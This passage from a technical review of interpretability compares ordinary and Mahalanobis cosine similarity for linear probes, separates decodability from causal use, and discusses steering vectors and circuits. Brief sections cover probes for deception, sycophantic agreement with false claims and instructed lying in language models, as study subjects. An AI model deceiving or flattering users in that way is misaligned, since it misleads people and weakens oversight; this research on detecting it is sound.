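| u | v | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3/5 = −0.60 | 96/104 = 0.92 |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 24/26 = 0.92 | −75/125 = −0.60 |

The scores depend almost entirely on the first axis, where the weights agree in the first pair and have opposite signs in the second. This is true even though the first pair looks opposed overall and the second looks nearly parallel.

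In the truth data, too, most ordinary cosines between the probes were close to zero, including those for pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The definitional probe, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The activations have such a low effective dimension that the training data hardly constrained the probes' weights along most directions. Those weights lower the ordinary cosine but barely affect the scores.

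Unlike the ordinary cosine, the Mahalanobis cosine can differ between the two directions of transfer, because Σ comes from the test task. It could therefore explain some asymmetries in transfer, such as the one Son and colleagues found between probes for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. It can't explain all of them, because accuracy also depends on the offset, which the Mahalanobis cosine doesn't include.

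### How well does each cosine predict transfer?

In the spectrum study, a linear fit predicting AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues then repeated the comparison in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, using 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification.

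| Probes | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truth, Llama 3.3 70B, three other layers | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Gender, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truth, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The first row covers the same model and layer as the original study, so the ordinary cosine's R² fell from 0.56 to 0.44 when the analysis changed.

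The advantage depends on correlations between coordinates. When the follow-up kept the variances but set all the covariances to zero, the R² for general language tasks dropped from 0.94 to 0.002. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance therefore cannot replace using the full covariance.

### Why is the relationship almost a straight line?

The follow-up paper derives the relationship for two classes of equal size. Let δ be the difference between the class means in the test task and S the within-class covariance. The separation that a transferred probe w achieves is:

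s = w·δ / √(wᵀSw)

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the difference between two such scores has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀSw, so:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next step compares w with the test task's own Fisher direction, S⁻¹δ, which achieves the largest possible separation, z = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ). With balanced classes, the total covariance is Σ = S + δδᵀ/4. Substituting these into the definition gives:

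cos_Σ = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). In this limit, AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are both S-shaped functions of s that bend in nearly the same way, so plotting AUROC against the cosine gives an almost straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine (large z) | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
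| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the test task's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then practically the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the correct labels, which for balanced classes is exactly s/√(4 + s²). AUROC also measures how well those scores match the labels, so an R² of 0.98 between the cosine and AUROC mostly relates two measures of the same performance.

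The reported values of z support this reading, although they are too large to be true separations. They range from 22 to about 2,700, while under the Gaussian assumption even an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a separation of 4.4. The paper computed z on the same half of the data that it used to fit the reference probe. That half always had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so the probe could fit its training labels almost perfectly whatever the true separation.

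The result still helps explain why ordinary cosines are misleading. It is less useful for predicting transfer, because the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new task, and researchers who have those examples can test the old probe on them directly.

### When the relationship fails

The follow-up tested four departures from its assumptions, the first two on real activations and the others on synthetic data.

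| Departure | R² | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance S instead of Σ | 0.83 | The cosine becomes s/z, so AUROC follows a curve |
| Difference-of-means probes | 0.79 | The reference is no longer the Fisher direction |
| Weak separation, with z from 0.1 to 2 | 0.67 | Each task has its own slope |
| Class imbalance, with one class making up 50% down to 0.4% | 0.84 | The slope gets steeper as imbalance grows |

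The covariance error is easy to make because the Fisher direction uses S. For weak separation, the formula gives a slope at the centre of 0.25 when z is 1 and 0.40 when z is 2. Each task still lies close to a line, but the line depends on z. Class imbalance also changes the slope, because the 1/4 in Σ = S + δδᵀ/4 is the value of p(1 − p) for balanced classes, where p is the share of positive examples. At p = 0.01, this factor is about 1/25 of that value.

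The failure for difference-of-means probes matters most in practice because many studies of similar directions use these probes, including the one by Son and colleagues. Rescaling an axis changes classifier weights and differences of means in opposite ways, so uᵀΣv stays the same for the weights but not for the differences of means. For differences of means, researchers can either replace Σ with Σ⁻¹ or convert the directions into Fisher directions before computing uᵀΣv.

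### An inner product based on the output vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also reject the ordinary cosine, but for a different reason. A language model computes a final vector λ for the text so far and has an output vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. The next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products λ·γ. Doubling one coordinate of every γ and halving the same coordinate of every λ leaves these probabilities unchanged but changes the cosines between output vectors. Training on next-token probabilities therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of cosines over another.

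Park and colleagues choose among them by requiring that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is uninformative about the other. This narrows the choice without settling it, and they adopt the simplest remaining option, the causal inner product:

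⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

In LLaMA-2 7B, they computed directions for 27 concepts from pairs of words and found that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under this product. The ordinary inner product did almost as well in that model but failed in Gemma 2B. The two products also differed within LLaMA-2, where the English-to-French direction had little ordinary similarity to French-to-German but a high causal similarity, as expected for two concepts that both involve French.

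*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, objects that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is expected because multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ evens out the variance of the output vectors. The cosines between random word differences then have a standard deviation of only about 1/√d, as in a d-dimensional space with equal variance in every direction. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore the default, so the high similarities between related concepts are better evidence for the method than the orthogonality is.

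The causal inner product and the Mahalanobis cosine both stay the same when the units change, but they are computed from different data. The causal inner product uses one matrix per model, computed from the vocabulary without any task data, and Park and colleagues don't extend it to intermediate layers. The Mahalanobis cosine uses the activations of a particular task at a particular layer. One can't replace the other, because the vocabulary and activation spaces are organised differently. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that concept directions computed from output vectors lie mostly along high-variance axes of the vocabulary, while those in the activations lie mostly along low-variance axes.

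### What transfer shows about the model

A Mahalanobis cosine of 1 means that two probes give proportional scores, apart from a constant, on one dataset. The probes can still read different directions. Suppose one set of components writes a label y (+1 or −1) to the first coordinate of the stream, and an unrelated set writes the same label to the second, each with independent noise of variance 0.1. Two probes that each read only one of these coordinates, the first and the second respectively, have an ordinary cosine of 0. Their scores have a correlation of 1/1.1 = 0.91, so each would transfer almost perfectly to the other's task.

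Probes can also agree because both detect something in the text. *Rift* (2026) trained probes for deception on one subject, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as science. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the deceptive examples shared a template across subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template rather than deception. It proposes a stricter test of training probes on one format of deception and testing them on another.

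Two truth probes could both detect a by-product of answering, even if their tasks don't share a template. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the internal states behind some false answers largely overlap with those behind correct ones. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. Probes that detect recall would transfer between any two tasks where recall usually leads to correct answers.

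Poor transfer doesn't show whether tasks share components either. Truth probes fail on sycophantic lying, but that doesn't show that separate circuits produce the two behaviours. Circuit-level studies are needed to test that.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats direction, activity and effect as separate properties of the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. It constructs two features that have identical directions but are never active together, and two that have perpendicular directions but are always active together. It also proves that features with nearly parallel directions can have opposing effects on the model's output, because a direction's effect can vary between inputs.

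## Does the model use the direction a probe finds?

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations, and the model uses it if changing it inside the model changes the output. Two probe directions can be nearly parallel because both probes detect a by-product that the model doesn't use in either task.

Suppose a label z is +1 or −1, and three coordinates of the residual stream have these values:

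| Coordinate | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z + noise of variance 0.1 | z + noise of variance 0.1 |
| x₂ | z + noise of variance 1 | noise of variance 1 |
| x₃ | noise of variance 1 | z + noise of variance 1 |

Later components read only x₂ in task A and only x₃ in task B, and nothing reads x₁. The Fisher directions are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the coordinates the model uses in the two tasks are perpendicular.

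*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can decode a property that later layers never use. This may be true of the general truth directions that slightly worsened a model's answers when used for steering.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe with enough capacity can learn even random labels. They proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label, as a baseline for accuracy. This baseline helps test whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn the labels, but it can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

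Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. Their method, amnesic probing, removes that information with iterative nullspace projection and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), amnesic probing showed that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is for the task. Later work added the requirements that such a test remove all of the target information and leave unrelated information alone.

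### Removing what a probe reads

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to complete bracket sequences such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 in harder versions of the task, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Stopping each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when a random connection was blocked.

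These interventions differ in severity, because blocking the connection cuts off everything the closing bracket receives directly from its partner. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the attention head uses the depth and distance directions to locate the right bracket. So the model may use the depth direction even though it can evidently do without it.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features separately by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. On held-out statements, removing features that ranked highly in both changed 12% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and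 removing random features changed 1%.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so it was likely to have the largest effect on the answer. The effect on the probe is more informative. In the main experiment, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, while removing the features in both rankings shifted it by 5%. So the features that most affect a probe's score can have less effect on the answer than other features do. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions probably hadn't just broken it.

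### The date-arithmetic study

Fadnavis and colleagues found a much larger gap when they asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. They trained a ridge-regression probe on 3,650 prompts, ten for each day of the year. Because the calendar repeats, the probe predicted the sine and cosine of the day's position on a circle. It explained 98.1% of the variance on held-out prompts.

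They then removed various directions at the same layer and tested the model on duration questions. Without any intervention, it answered 42% correctly.

| Directions removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Date probe | 0.6 |
| Four from iterative nullspace projection | 0.0 |
| Four from LEACE, another method for erasing concepts | −1.0 (a slight rise) |
| Four random directions, on average | 0.04 |
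| Four directions with the most variance | 18.5 |
| Four from distributed alignment search | 42.0 |

Distributed alignment search, a method for finding directions that affect the output, found four directions whose removal reduced accuracy to zero. The average angle between these and the probe's directions was about 88 degrees, as expected for random subspaces of the same size. The same contrast appeared in single-digit addition. A probe could decode the answer perfectly, but removing its directions did not reduce accuracy, while removing the directions the search found reduced it from 100% to 32%.

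The angle between the probe's directions and those found by the search is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's directions. The four directions with the most variance were also about 87 degrees from those found by the search, yet removing these four lowered performance by 18.5 points.

The removal results are better evidence, because they show that the model doesn't depend on the particular combination of directions that the probe uses. The model may still use dates, though. Twelve months can differ along as many as 11 directions, so removing two or four directions may leave enough information to tell the months apart.

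A high R² is also easier to achieve than it seems. The days of one month cover only a twelfth of the circle. A probe that knew the month but not the day could predict the middle of that arc every time, and with a = π/12 its score would be:

R² = (sin a / a)² ≈ 0.977

This helps explain the study's result for Pythia 1.4B, where a probe reached an R² of 0.956 before the network was trained. Each month's name starts with its own random vector, and untrained layers can pass on enough of it for a probe to distinguish the months.

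An untrained network has no learned mechanism for date arithmetic, but probes for two date tasks could still have similar directions because they read the same random vectors. Researchers can check for this by computing the cosine between the two probe directions in an untrained copy of their model. If the cosine is as high there as in the trained model, the similarity is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

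### Why the probe and the causal directions can differ

Fadnavis and colleagues explain the gap by comparing what each method optimises. Let x be an activation with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let c be the average of z·x, where z is the quantity to decode. The direction u whose score correlates best with z maximises:

(u·c)² / (uᵀΣu)

The solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹c, so it depends on how the activations vary and how they relate to z, but not on how later layers use them.

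The effect of removing a direction does depend on the later layers. For an output f and a unit vector u, a first-order approximation gives:

f(x) − f(x − (u·x)u) ≈ (u·x)(u·g)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If the activations vary equally in every direction, and independently of the gradient, the average squared effect of removing direction u is proportional to uᵀGu, where G is the average of ggᵀ. Removing the direction to which the output is most sensitive then does the most damage. If the variances are unequal, the effect also depends on the covariance, because removing a high-variance direction changes the activation more.

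In task A of the opening example, the probe direction is (10, 1, 0) and the gradient points along (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is only 0.10. Removing the probe direction leaves 89% of the label's signal in x₂.

This argument shows that the two directions can differ, but they may also match. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found both outcomes in models that handle text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along one axis was perfectly accurate at layer 5, and changing activations along that axis had the largest effect at the same layer. In BAGEL, a probe worked at some layers, but changing activations along a single direction had no effect.

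Fadnavis and colleagues' check supports the gradient explanation only weakly. The main gradient directions were 85.3 degrees from those found by the search, compared with 87.6 degrees for random directions. Removing four of the gradient directions lowered performance by 5 or 6 points, compared with 42 points for removing the directions found by the search.

### How distributed alignment search works

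In its standard form, distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that carries a particular variable. For the first date in a duration question, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on a base question and on a source question with a different first date.
2. Replace the part of the base activation inside a candidate subspace with the matching part of the source activation.
3. Compare the output with the correct answer for the base question after changing its first date to the source's.
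4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent, and repeat with other pairs until the outputs match.

If the rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the second step is:

h′ = h_base + UᵀU(h_source − h_base)

There are 99 days from March 15th to June 22nd. If the source question starts on April 15th, a successful swap should change the answer to 68, which merely breaking the model would not do.

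Fadnavis and colleagues trained a subspace in a different way. They did not swap values between questions, but removed the subspace from the activation:

h′ = h − UᵀUh

The paper is inconsistent about the training objective. Its method section and pseudocode describe minimising the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer after the removal, but its list of notation describes maximising it. The negative log-likelihood falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, so minimising it would find directions that the model can lose without harm.

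The results fit only the second version. For Gemma 2 2B, the reported final losses range from about −70 to −119, but a negative log-likelihood can't be below zero. These losses make sense if the training program reversed the sign and minimised the result. The search therefore looked for the directions whose removal did the most damage.

### Do the four directions carry dates?

A search for directions whose removal damages a model's answers can find one that doesn't encode the variable of interest. Suppose the activations for every duration question have the value 5 along some direction, and later layers need that value to produce a number. Setting it to zero would ruin every answer, even though it contains no information about the dates. Replacing it with its average over many duration questions would leave the answers unchanged, because the average is also 5.

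Several results suggest that the removal broke the model's answers instead of deleting the dates. After the removal, none of the model's responses began with a whole number. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer rose by about 69, so the answer's probability fell by a factor of roughly 10³⁰. A model that had lost the dates but still answered with a number of days could guess evenly between 1 and 365, which would give a negative log-likelihood of only ln 365, or about 5.9.

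The sparse-autoencoder features closest to the four directions at this layer respond mainly to "is" and other forms of "to be". Removing the four directions also took away about 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for the four random directions used as a comparison.

The damage was fairly specific. The same removal left accuracy at 100% on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, although it fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about what remains after taking some items away. On duration questions with different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. The four directions also resemble the vectors for month names more than those for other words, so they may contain some information about dates.

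These controls rule out general damage to the model, but not damage to the way it recognises or answers duration questions. A search that maximises errors on one type of question should find directions specific to that type, whether or not they encode the dates.

Swapping the four coordinates between two questions would be a better test, but the study reports no such swap within a model. In a related experiment, Fadnavis and colleagues shifted the coordinates towards another date and adjusted the activation so that the probe still gave nearly the right day. In the four-dimensional subspace, the nearest match among the 365 days moved by 71 days, while the probe's error was 5.7 days. They describe this as a change in the model's mechanism that the probe missed, but they measured the shift in the activations, not in the model's answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the model used a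 different date.

A swap along a direction can change the output as expected even if the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose x₁ equals z but does not affect the output, while x₂ is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along (1, 1) with the source's gives (0, 1). The output changes as if the model had read z, but it changes only because the swap made x₂ nonzero, and x₂ never carries z in normal use.

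### Steering vectors for chain-of-thought faithfulness

Steering is another way to test whether a direction affects behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The study computed steering vectors from the difference in mean activations between written reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not. Steering with these vectors reliably increased how often Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue, but the other two models showed no reliable increase.

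In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but the study describes the behavioural effect of steering with them as null. This slightly understates the effect, because mentions rose by about 5 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of these cosines compare vectors from different layers, but the vectors for GPQA and BBH, a set of reasoning problems, came from the same layer and had a cosine of 0.46. Steering still had almost no effect on BBH.

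In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, the BBH vector increased mentions of the cue on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. The two vectors came from layers 3 and 10. The layers in between could turn a change along the earlier vector into a change along the later one, so the low cosine doesn't show that the vectors work through different mechanisms.

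The study also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors trained at the same layer by gradient descent on the text that the model should produce. They were nearly perpendicular, with cosines within 0.04 of zero. On MMLU, every method increased mentions in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 points. But the cosines came from GPQA, where the difference-of-means vector increased mentions by only 6 points, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 9. So the study doesn't show that nearly perpendicular vectors had the same clear effect in a single setting.

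High similarity between vectors did not guarantee that steering with them would have an effect either. When the study computed vectors from template-based reasoning at a middle layer, the vectors for different cues had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B. Steering had no reliable effect in the 4B model, although the steering experiments used other layers. The shared templates may also have contributed to the similarity.

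How well a vector worked on a new question set depended mainly on that set, not on the vector's source. The vectors may all have influenced the same feature, or adding almost any vector of similar length may have increased mentions on MMLU. Steering with random vectors of the same length could distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include this test.

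## Can different circuits produce the same direction?

Different circuits can produce the same probe direction, because a probe measures only the total of what the components write to the residual stream. Conversely, one attention head can serve two tasks whose probe directions are perpendicular. There are examples in real language models of shared heads with different directions, but much less evidence of different heads with the same direction.

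### Two toy models

Let u be a unit vector, and let the label y be +1 or −1. Suppose head 1 adds y·u to the residual stream only in task A, and head 2 adds y·u only in task B. The difference between the class means is 2u in both tasks, so the cosine similarity is 1 even though a different head writes the direction in each task.

Now suppose that head 1 writes in both tasks, adding y·u in task A and y·v in task B. The cosine is 0, although the writer is the same. A head can do this because its output depends on what it reads. It takes a vector x from the token it attends to and adds Wx to the stream, where W is a fixed matrix. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, and let:

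W = upᵀ + vqᵀ

This head writes y·u when the token it attends to contains y·p, and y·v when the token contains y·q.

If later components read the label from whichever direction carries it, the two models respond to the usual tests as follows.

| | Separate writers | One head, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between probe directions | 1 | 0 |
| Task A's probe on task B | Perfect | No better than guessing |
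| Removing u from the stream | Both tasks fail | Only task A fails |
| Ablating head 1 | Only task A fails | Both tasks fail |

In both models, cosine similarity, transfer and removing the direction all suggest the wrong conclusion about the writers. But if the same component reads u in both tasks, the model with separate writers still shares the later part of its mechanism.

In a real model, many heads write along a direction at once, so two circuits can overlap partly. Suppose heads 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3, 1 and 0 along u in task A, and 1, 0 and 3 in task B. Both totals are 4, so the cosine between the directions is still 1, but the cosine between the two lists of contributions is 0.3. Computing this second cosine requires the output of each head.

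### Different heads with matching signals

The closest natural example comes from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The recipient, Kelly, is named second here, but the task also has a version in which the recipient is named first.

How strongly an attention head attends from one token to another depends on a score, xᵀΩz, where x and z are the stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. Since x is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score is a sum too. The study splits the score into each component's contribution along each of Ω's main directions, then removes the largest contributions one by one until the head no longer attends to the second token. The removed contributions are the head's incoming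 signals.

The study chose the most typical circuit for each name order, added up the signals reaching each head, and computed cosines between the totals. The total for head 2 in layer 3, with the recipient named second, closely matched the total for head 7 in layer 4, with the recipient named first. This is a match between readers, whereas the toy model has two writers. But a feature can also have several writers. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that the study labels "second item in a parallel pair".

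The reverse also occurs in these circuits. Head 9 in layer 9 moves the recipient's name to the output in both versions, but its incoming signals at the final token had a negative cosine similarity between versions. When the recipient is named second, the head identifies the name using the "second item" feature. That feature would pick out the wrong person when the recipient is named first, so the circuit for that version uses more general cues about sentence structure.

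These cosines compare one representative prompt for each name order, and a language model wrote the feature labels. The two versions also belong to the same task, so the example shows how a circuit can vary within a task rather than between tasks.

### Different routes to one probe's score

Different circuits can produce the score of even a single probe. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B. To trace what produced the score on each prompt, they replaced the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that approximates each layer's output as a sum of a few features. They could then follow each feature's contribution to the score θ·x, where θ is the probe direction and x is the activation, and build a graph of features and connections for each prompt.

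The graphs differed between prompts but shared some features. In 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is a weak baseline, because a feature can't predict the score across many prompts unless it is active in many of them. The shared features also don't always represent the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts but was almost equally active on positive and negative ones, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment.

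Palit and colleagues also compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the model's next word. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph reduced the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features found only in the next word's graph always changed the word but left the score at 101.8. This separation is partly a result of how the groups were defined, since each excludes the features shared by both graphs. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the shared features cut the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next word in 67% of prompts.

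Two tasks' probe scores could therefore depend on the same features while their answers depend on different ones. The study can't show whether concepts with similar directions have similar graphs, because Palit and colleagues made the four directions nearly perpendicular by subtracting from each one its components along the earlier ones. The largest remaining cosine between any two directions was 0.069. This subtraction would make the directions nearly perpendicular in any model, though Palit and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model itself represents the concepts separately.

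### Two algorithms for modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic offer a cleaner test because researchers can work out the whole computation. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. The networks placed the numbers on circles, with the number a at (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing. The paper describes two algorithms that start from this representation.

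The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, which gives the point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)). The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the answer, so finding the line gives the answer. But the distance from the centre depends on a − b. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network needs several circles with different spacings to avoid errors on such pairs.

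For each candidate answer c, the algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock formula was a better fit for a network with ordinary attention, since the accuracy of a single circle did not depend on a − b. A probe for a number's position on the circle would work in both networks without revealing this difference.

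A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes that the algorithms are different, arguing that both kinds of network implement an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one.

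Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and trained hundreds more. In both published networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc, with over 99% of their variance in two dimensions. Neuron activity in the Clock network also depended on a − b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

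This argument is strongest at the level of neuron groups, but some differences remain at a lower level. Zhong and colleagues measured whether a network's output responds similarly to small changes in either input, and found an average cosine between the two responses of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network. The statistical comparison by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a small but significant difference between the two designs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, mentions the proposed unification but still cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that a task can have several algorithmic solutions. Whether the two networks count as having different mechanisms depends on how finely one describes them.

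### Is there a documented case with two tasks?

Backup heads may be another way for different circuits to produce the same direction. They contribute little to a task until researchers ablate the heads that normally perform it, and then they take over. If a backup head writes along the same direction as the head it replaces, then two different heads can produce that direction.

Pandey reports a result that would fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of 57 important heads with their averages raised the rate at which the model agreed with users' false claims by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole stream raised the rate by 10.5 points. Pandey suggests that other parts of the model compensated for the missing heads, but does not identify those parts. The 57 heads, about 1% of the total, may also have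 supplied only a small part of the direction.

None of these examples includes a measured cosine between probe directions for two distinct tasks. The cosines in the name-order study compare incoming signals in two versions of one task. The study of probe scores has one direction per concept and many prompts. The modular-addition networks all perform the same task, and a cosine between their probes would mean little because each separately trained network has its own coordinates.

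The case that different components can write the same direction therefore rests on arithmetic and partial examples. These are enough to show that a high cosine similarity does not imply a shared circuit, but not how often similar directions come from different circuits. Few studies measure both the directions and the components that write them, so the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

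### Shared components with different directions

The reverse case, different directions from the same circuit, is easier to find. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three ways of computing a steering vector for refusal: a difference of means, training on example responses, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

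One study traced the circuit through which each steering vector changed the model's responses by estimating how much each connection contributed to the difference between the steered and unsteered outputs. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the difference-of-means vector's effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

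These circuits start at the layer where the vector is added, so they contain the components that read the direction but not those that write it. All three vectors also target the same behaviour, and any successful method has to make the model produce similar words. The low cosines are less surprising given that Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and that the methods agreed on some of the important coordinates. The vectors probably differ mostly in coordinates that matter little.

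Directions can differ for a reason unrelated to the mechanism. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 in two artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the numbers. For every answer, they computed the average activation in each language and subtracted that language's overall mean. The resulting vectors varied within closely overlapping subspaces in the two languages, but the two vectors for the same answer had an average cosine of only 0.015.

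This is because addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If every number is doubled, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. The network can therefore use one circle for both languages but put the second language's 7 where the first language has 14. There are 12,656 relabellings of this kind. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained the network to pick the larger of two numbers, only the correct matching fitted both tasks, and the average cosine rose to 0.843.

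Removing the main circular directions reduced accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network, so they were essential to the computation. The near-zero cosine in the first network is therefore compatible with a shared method of addition, although the overlap between subspaces doesn't prove that the method was the same.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found a similar pattern in natural languages. When the multilingual model mGPT completed English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the sentences about giving, it used mostly the same heads and MLP layers. The signals between these components were partly specific to each language and differed more between less closely related languages.

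### The study of sycophancy and lying

Shared heads also appear in misaligned models, since three fine-tuned models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* had three of their top five heads in common. Pandey goes further by comparing both heads and directions between tasks, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study used four kinds of prompt:

- **Sycophancy:** the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct.
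- **Factual lying:** the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. Despite the name, the model does not have to lie.
- **Instructed lying:** the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood, or to answer honestly.
- **Opinion agreement:** the model agrees or disagrees with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza.

To measure each head's importance, Pandey subtracted its average output in one class from its average output in the other and took the length of the difference. In a model with N heads, the study compared the top √N heads for each task, so chance would give about one shared head. Sycophancy and factual lying shared 40 to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

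Six of the models also have measured cosines. The last column gives the value that 95% of comparisons with permuted labels stayed below.

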